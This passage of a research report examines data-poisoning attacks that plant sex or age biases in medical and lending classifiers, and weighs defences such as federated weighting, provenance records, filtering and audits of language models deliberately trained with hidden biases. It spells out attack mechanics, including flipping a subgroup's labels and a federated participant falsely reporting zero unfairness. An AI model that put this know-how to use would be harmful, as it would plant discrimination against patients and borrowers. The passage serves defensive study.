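A small gap also doesn't prove that the classifier still finds cancer. As Jones and colleagues argued, a model that can't distinguish the groups spreads the effect of false labels over everyone. Suppose the attacker relabels every man's cancer as healthy, the sexes are equally common, and the classifier can't tell them apart. It will then learn to give every scan half its true probability of cancer. With a cut-off of 50%, it will miss every cancer in both sexes, and the gap will be zero. The study's main results give the gap under attack but not each sex's true positive rate, so they don't rule this out.

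### When the attribute is clinically useful

Removing age can also discard information that a doctor would want. Suppose a disease affects 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones, and a sign on a scan is four times as common in patients with the disease at either age. An older patient with the sign has a 50% chance of disease, and a younger one has 17%. If the two age groups are the same size and the classifier can't use age, it will estimate a 36% chance for both patients. With a cut-off of 40%, it won't flag the older patient.

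In the lung study, the removal did not visibly reduce performance when there was no attack. Accuracy for cancer within one year stayed at 98.6%, but accuracy is a weak measure here because few people in a screening trial develop cancer that soon. The AUC, which is more informative, rose slightly. In Sharma's tests on other models, removing age and sex always lowered the AUC, but probably because the classifiers lost a shortcut rather than signs of disease.

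A hospital may be able to keep the useful part of the association between age and glaucoma by removing age from the image data and then adjusting the prediction with disease rates from a trusted source. This would prevent the poisoned labels from determining the effect of age. The method works only if the program can separate signs of age from signs of disease, which may be difficult because ageing and glaucoma affect the same part of the eye.

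### Limiting a malicious participant in federated learning

In federated learning, the server doesn't see the records and can't audit them. Fairis, the defence that Trivedi and colleagues published in 2026, instead asks each participant to report the equal opportunity difference of its own model, F. The server gives participant k the weight

ωₖ = (η − Fₖ) / Σ(η − Fⱼ),

where η is a setting slightly above 1. If three banks report gaps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 and η is 1.01, their weights are 44%, 44% and 11%. The server also limits the size of each update, because an attacker could otherwise compensate for a low weight by sending a larger change.

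The researchers tested one attacker among three participants, so equal weighting would have given each a weight of 0.333. On a Taiwanese credit dataset, two attacks that lowered the accuracy of the attacker's model by less than four points resulted in weights of 0.198 and 0.152 for the attacker, 41% and 54% below an equal share. On Adult, the attacker received slightly more than an equal share at all but the highest attack strength, because the honest participants' models were already so unfair that the attacker's looked no worse. At the highest strength, the attacker's weight fell to 0.183, but its accuracy had also dropped by 20 points, which the server could notice anyway.

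Reducing the attacker's weight did not necessarily help the other participants, whose gaps on the Taiwanese data stayed between 0.41 and 0.54 with every method. Trivedi and colleagues identified an older method, FairTrade, as the strongest published defence against this kind of attack, but did not compare Fairis with it.

Fairis depends on the attacker reporting its own unfairness honestly. A malicious bank that reports zero unfairness gets the highest possible weight. Even honest reports can give the server a false picture. Suppose the repayers at bank 1 are 99 men and one woman, and those at bank 2 are one man and 99 women. If the shared model approves all the repayers at bank 1 and refuses all those at bank 2, each bank correctly reports a gap of zero, but across both banks the model approves 99% of the men who repay and 1% of the women.

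### Clean versions and provenance records

Developers who have a trusted earlier version of a dataset can compare the current version with it. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, proved that comparing samples from before and after an effective backdoor attack can reveal it. Their test measures how unusual an example would be in each dataset and builds a set of those that are not too unusual for each, designed to include a new example with a probability of at least, say, 90%. If the two datasets are independent and the order of the examples within each doesn't matter, a new example should fall in both sets at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. A lower figure is evidence of tampering.

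The test is guaranteed only to detect attacks better than guessing, though this holds even against attackers with unlimited computing power. In experiments, its error rates were within about a percentage point of a leading earlier detector's. Esfandiari and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an attack does not cover adding items to force spurious correlations. They think the test can detect such attacks, but the proof depends on an attack's success rate, which they have not defined for this case.

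They also consider added data more suspicious than altered data, because sudden growth in a public dataset would be alarming. Growth is less alarming in a lender's file, which gets larger every day.

A provenance record, which shows who supplied each example and label and when, can make a planted association easier to find. Suppose ten clinics each supply 800 X-rays of women, 180 of which show pneumonia, and one clinic marks half of its pneumonia cases as healthy. The recorded pneumonia rate for women falls from 22.5% to 21.4% across all ten clinics, but to 11.25% at that clinic. Clinics treat different kinds of patients, so the low rate doesn't prove an attack, but it is a reason to have experts relabel some of the clinic's images. If they confirm the mislabeling, the developer can remove that clinic's data and retrain.

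Provenance records are less useful against insiders. Esfandiari and colleagues note that standard security procedures don't stop someone who uses stolen credentials or has legitimate access. An employee who relabels data as part of the job would leave a provenance record that looks normal.

### Filtering without trusted data

A filter that has only the training data looks for records that don't fit the rest. This works poorly against realistic relabelled records, because their features are genuine. In the six-row loan table, record 4 describes a woman with a good income and little debt. If an attacker changes her label to "defaulted", the record still looks plausible, because her finances aren't unusual and some people in her position do default. Adding more records like hers makes the false pattern look more normal. The filter may also discard genuine records from small groups because they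 are rare.

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM, which repeatedly trains a model and discards the examples the model fits worst. They gave it the exact number of poisoned examples. When they attacked groups of face photographs with as many poisoned examples as genuine ones, TRIM reduced the damage for 40% of the groups and increased it for 42%. When they doubled the number of poisoned examples, TRIM reduced the damage to the worst-hit group from 48 percentage points to zero, but increased the damage to another group from 24 to 26 points.

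A synthetic example shows how TRIM, a defence that discards records the model fits badly, can make an attack worse. One group had 20 genuine records and 30 poisoned ones. The model learned the poisoned label, so it fitted the genuine records badly and TRIM discarded them. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a filter that removed records far from others with the same label also lowered accuracy under one version of F-Attack, from 76.8% with no defence to 65.5%.

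Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learning methods can't resist attacks on a subpopulation. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The population consists of k groups that don't overlap, and the learning method can tell which group each record belongs to.
- The method gives everyone in a group the same one of two labels, choosing the label that causes the fewest errors on that group's training records. It ignores all other groups.
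- No person checks the data.

The attacker copies every record in the smallest group and reverses the labels on the copies. Both labels are then equally common in that group, and nothing in the data shows which records are genuine. If n records are divided into k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k records, so the attacker needs to add at most n/k. According to the theorem, the probability that the method still makes all its original decisions is below one half. In a dataset of 1,000 records whose smallest group makes up 1% of the population, 20 poisoned records suffice more than 99% of the time.

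Real classifiers don't treat groups so separately. In the experiments, accuracy on a group never fell to zero, even when poisoned records outnumbered the group's genuine ones two to one. Jagielski and colleagues also point out that a developer could avoid the result by using a diverse, carefully labelled validation set, though whoever designs the set would need to know which groups an attacker might target.

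### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argued that planted and natural features can be indistinguishable, so their detector relies on the assumption that the planted feature is the strongest. Let g(k) be a model's average output on examples with a feature when exactly k of the model's training examples have that feature. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the change in average output from adding one more training example with the feature.

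In one experiment, researchers put a red square on 1% of the images in CIFAR-10 and gave those images the same label. They then trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data and compared models that had seen different numbers of red squares. The detector uses a faster approximation to find the group of training examples that best fits the definition of a strong feature, then removes those examples.

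This approach doesn't suit sex or age, because a planted association can do harm without being the strongest feature. If the detector selected sex, it would remove every woman from the training data, including those with correct labels, and leave the lender with no evidence about women.

### Weight decay and noise

Yang and colleagues tested two ways to stop networks from learning rare patterns. Weight decay discourages a network from relying on a feature that appears in only a few examples, and adding random noise to the training images makes a faint pattern harder to recognise. At the right strength, both methods reduced the pattern's effect, though neither removed it completely. Both also improved accuracy on images that contained the pattern, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

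Limiting the size of each training step reduced the effect only at the expense of accuracy, and two methods for making a trained network forget the patterned examples did not work. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the model, provides a guarantee against learning rare patterns. But the noise it adds during training can greatly reduce accuracy, and its guarantee weakens as the number of poisoned records grows.

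These methods rely on the pattern being rare, but sex and age are not rare. A penalty strong enough to stop a network from using sex could also stop it from using other features of similar strength.

### Auditing models with known biases

To measure how well an auditing method works, an auditor needs to know which biases a model has. In October 2026, Wang, Bau and Wallace released language models with planted biases for this purpose (*How to Train Your Model Organism*). Researchers call such models "model organisms", by analogy with laboratory animals. Each model answers multiple-choice medical questions and has one of three biases: it favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients.

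For each bias, the researchers generated 1,500 training questions that mentioned the relevant attribute, with the biased answer marked as correct, and 500 that did not mention it and kept the original answer. The second set taught the model to give the biased answer only for the target group. The researchers designed the training examples and chose the training method, which is far more control than most poisoning attackers have.

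A second language model then audited 163 of these models. For each one, it was given ten biased answers, questioned the model for up to 15 turns, and described the likely bias. A third model scored the description from 1 to 5. The auditor was best at identifying the racial bias and worst at identifying the age bias. It did better with models that mentioned the bias when explaining their answers (rank correlation 0.79).

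All three tools in the study that examine a model's internal activity improved the results for race. But for age, a technique that pushes the model towards honest answers lowered the average score by 0.21.

A hospital would face a harder task because it would not start with ten examples of the bias. All 163 models also had a planted bias, so the results don't show how often the auditor would wrongly flag an unbiased model as biased. Researchers can still use models like these to compare auditing methods on biases against people, rather than on artificial triggers.

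### Legal requirements in the EU and the United States

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, addresses both bias and poisoning in high-risk systems. These include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness and AI medical devices that need outside assessment before sale. Article 10 requires providers to document where their data came from, examine it for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent and correct those biases. It also lets providers process sensitive data such as race for this purpose, under strict conditions, when other data would not be enough. Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning "where appropriate". Neither article sets a maximum gap between groups or a minimum number of cases for an audit.

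As adopted, the Act applies these requirements to credit scoring from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, so providers need to check the dates in the amended text.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It lists data poisoning as a security risk and recommends that manufacturers describe their data sources, explain how they established the correct labels, and report performance by subgroups such as sex, age and race. FDA guidance is not legally binding, even in final form. Since March 2023, a separate law has required manufacturers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to have a plan for dealing with security vulnerabilities and to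 provide reasonable assurance that the devices are secure. The law does not mention poisoned training data or bias.
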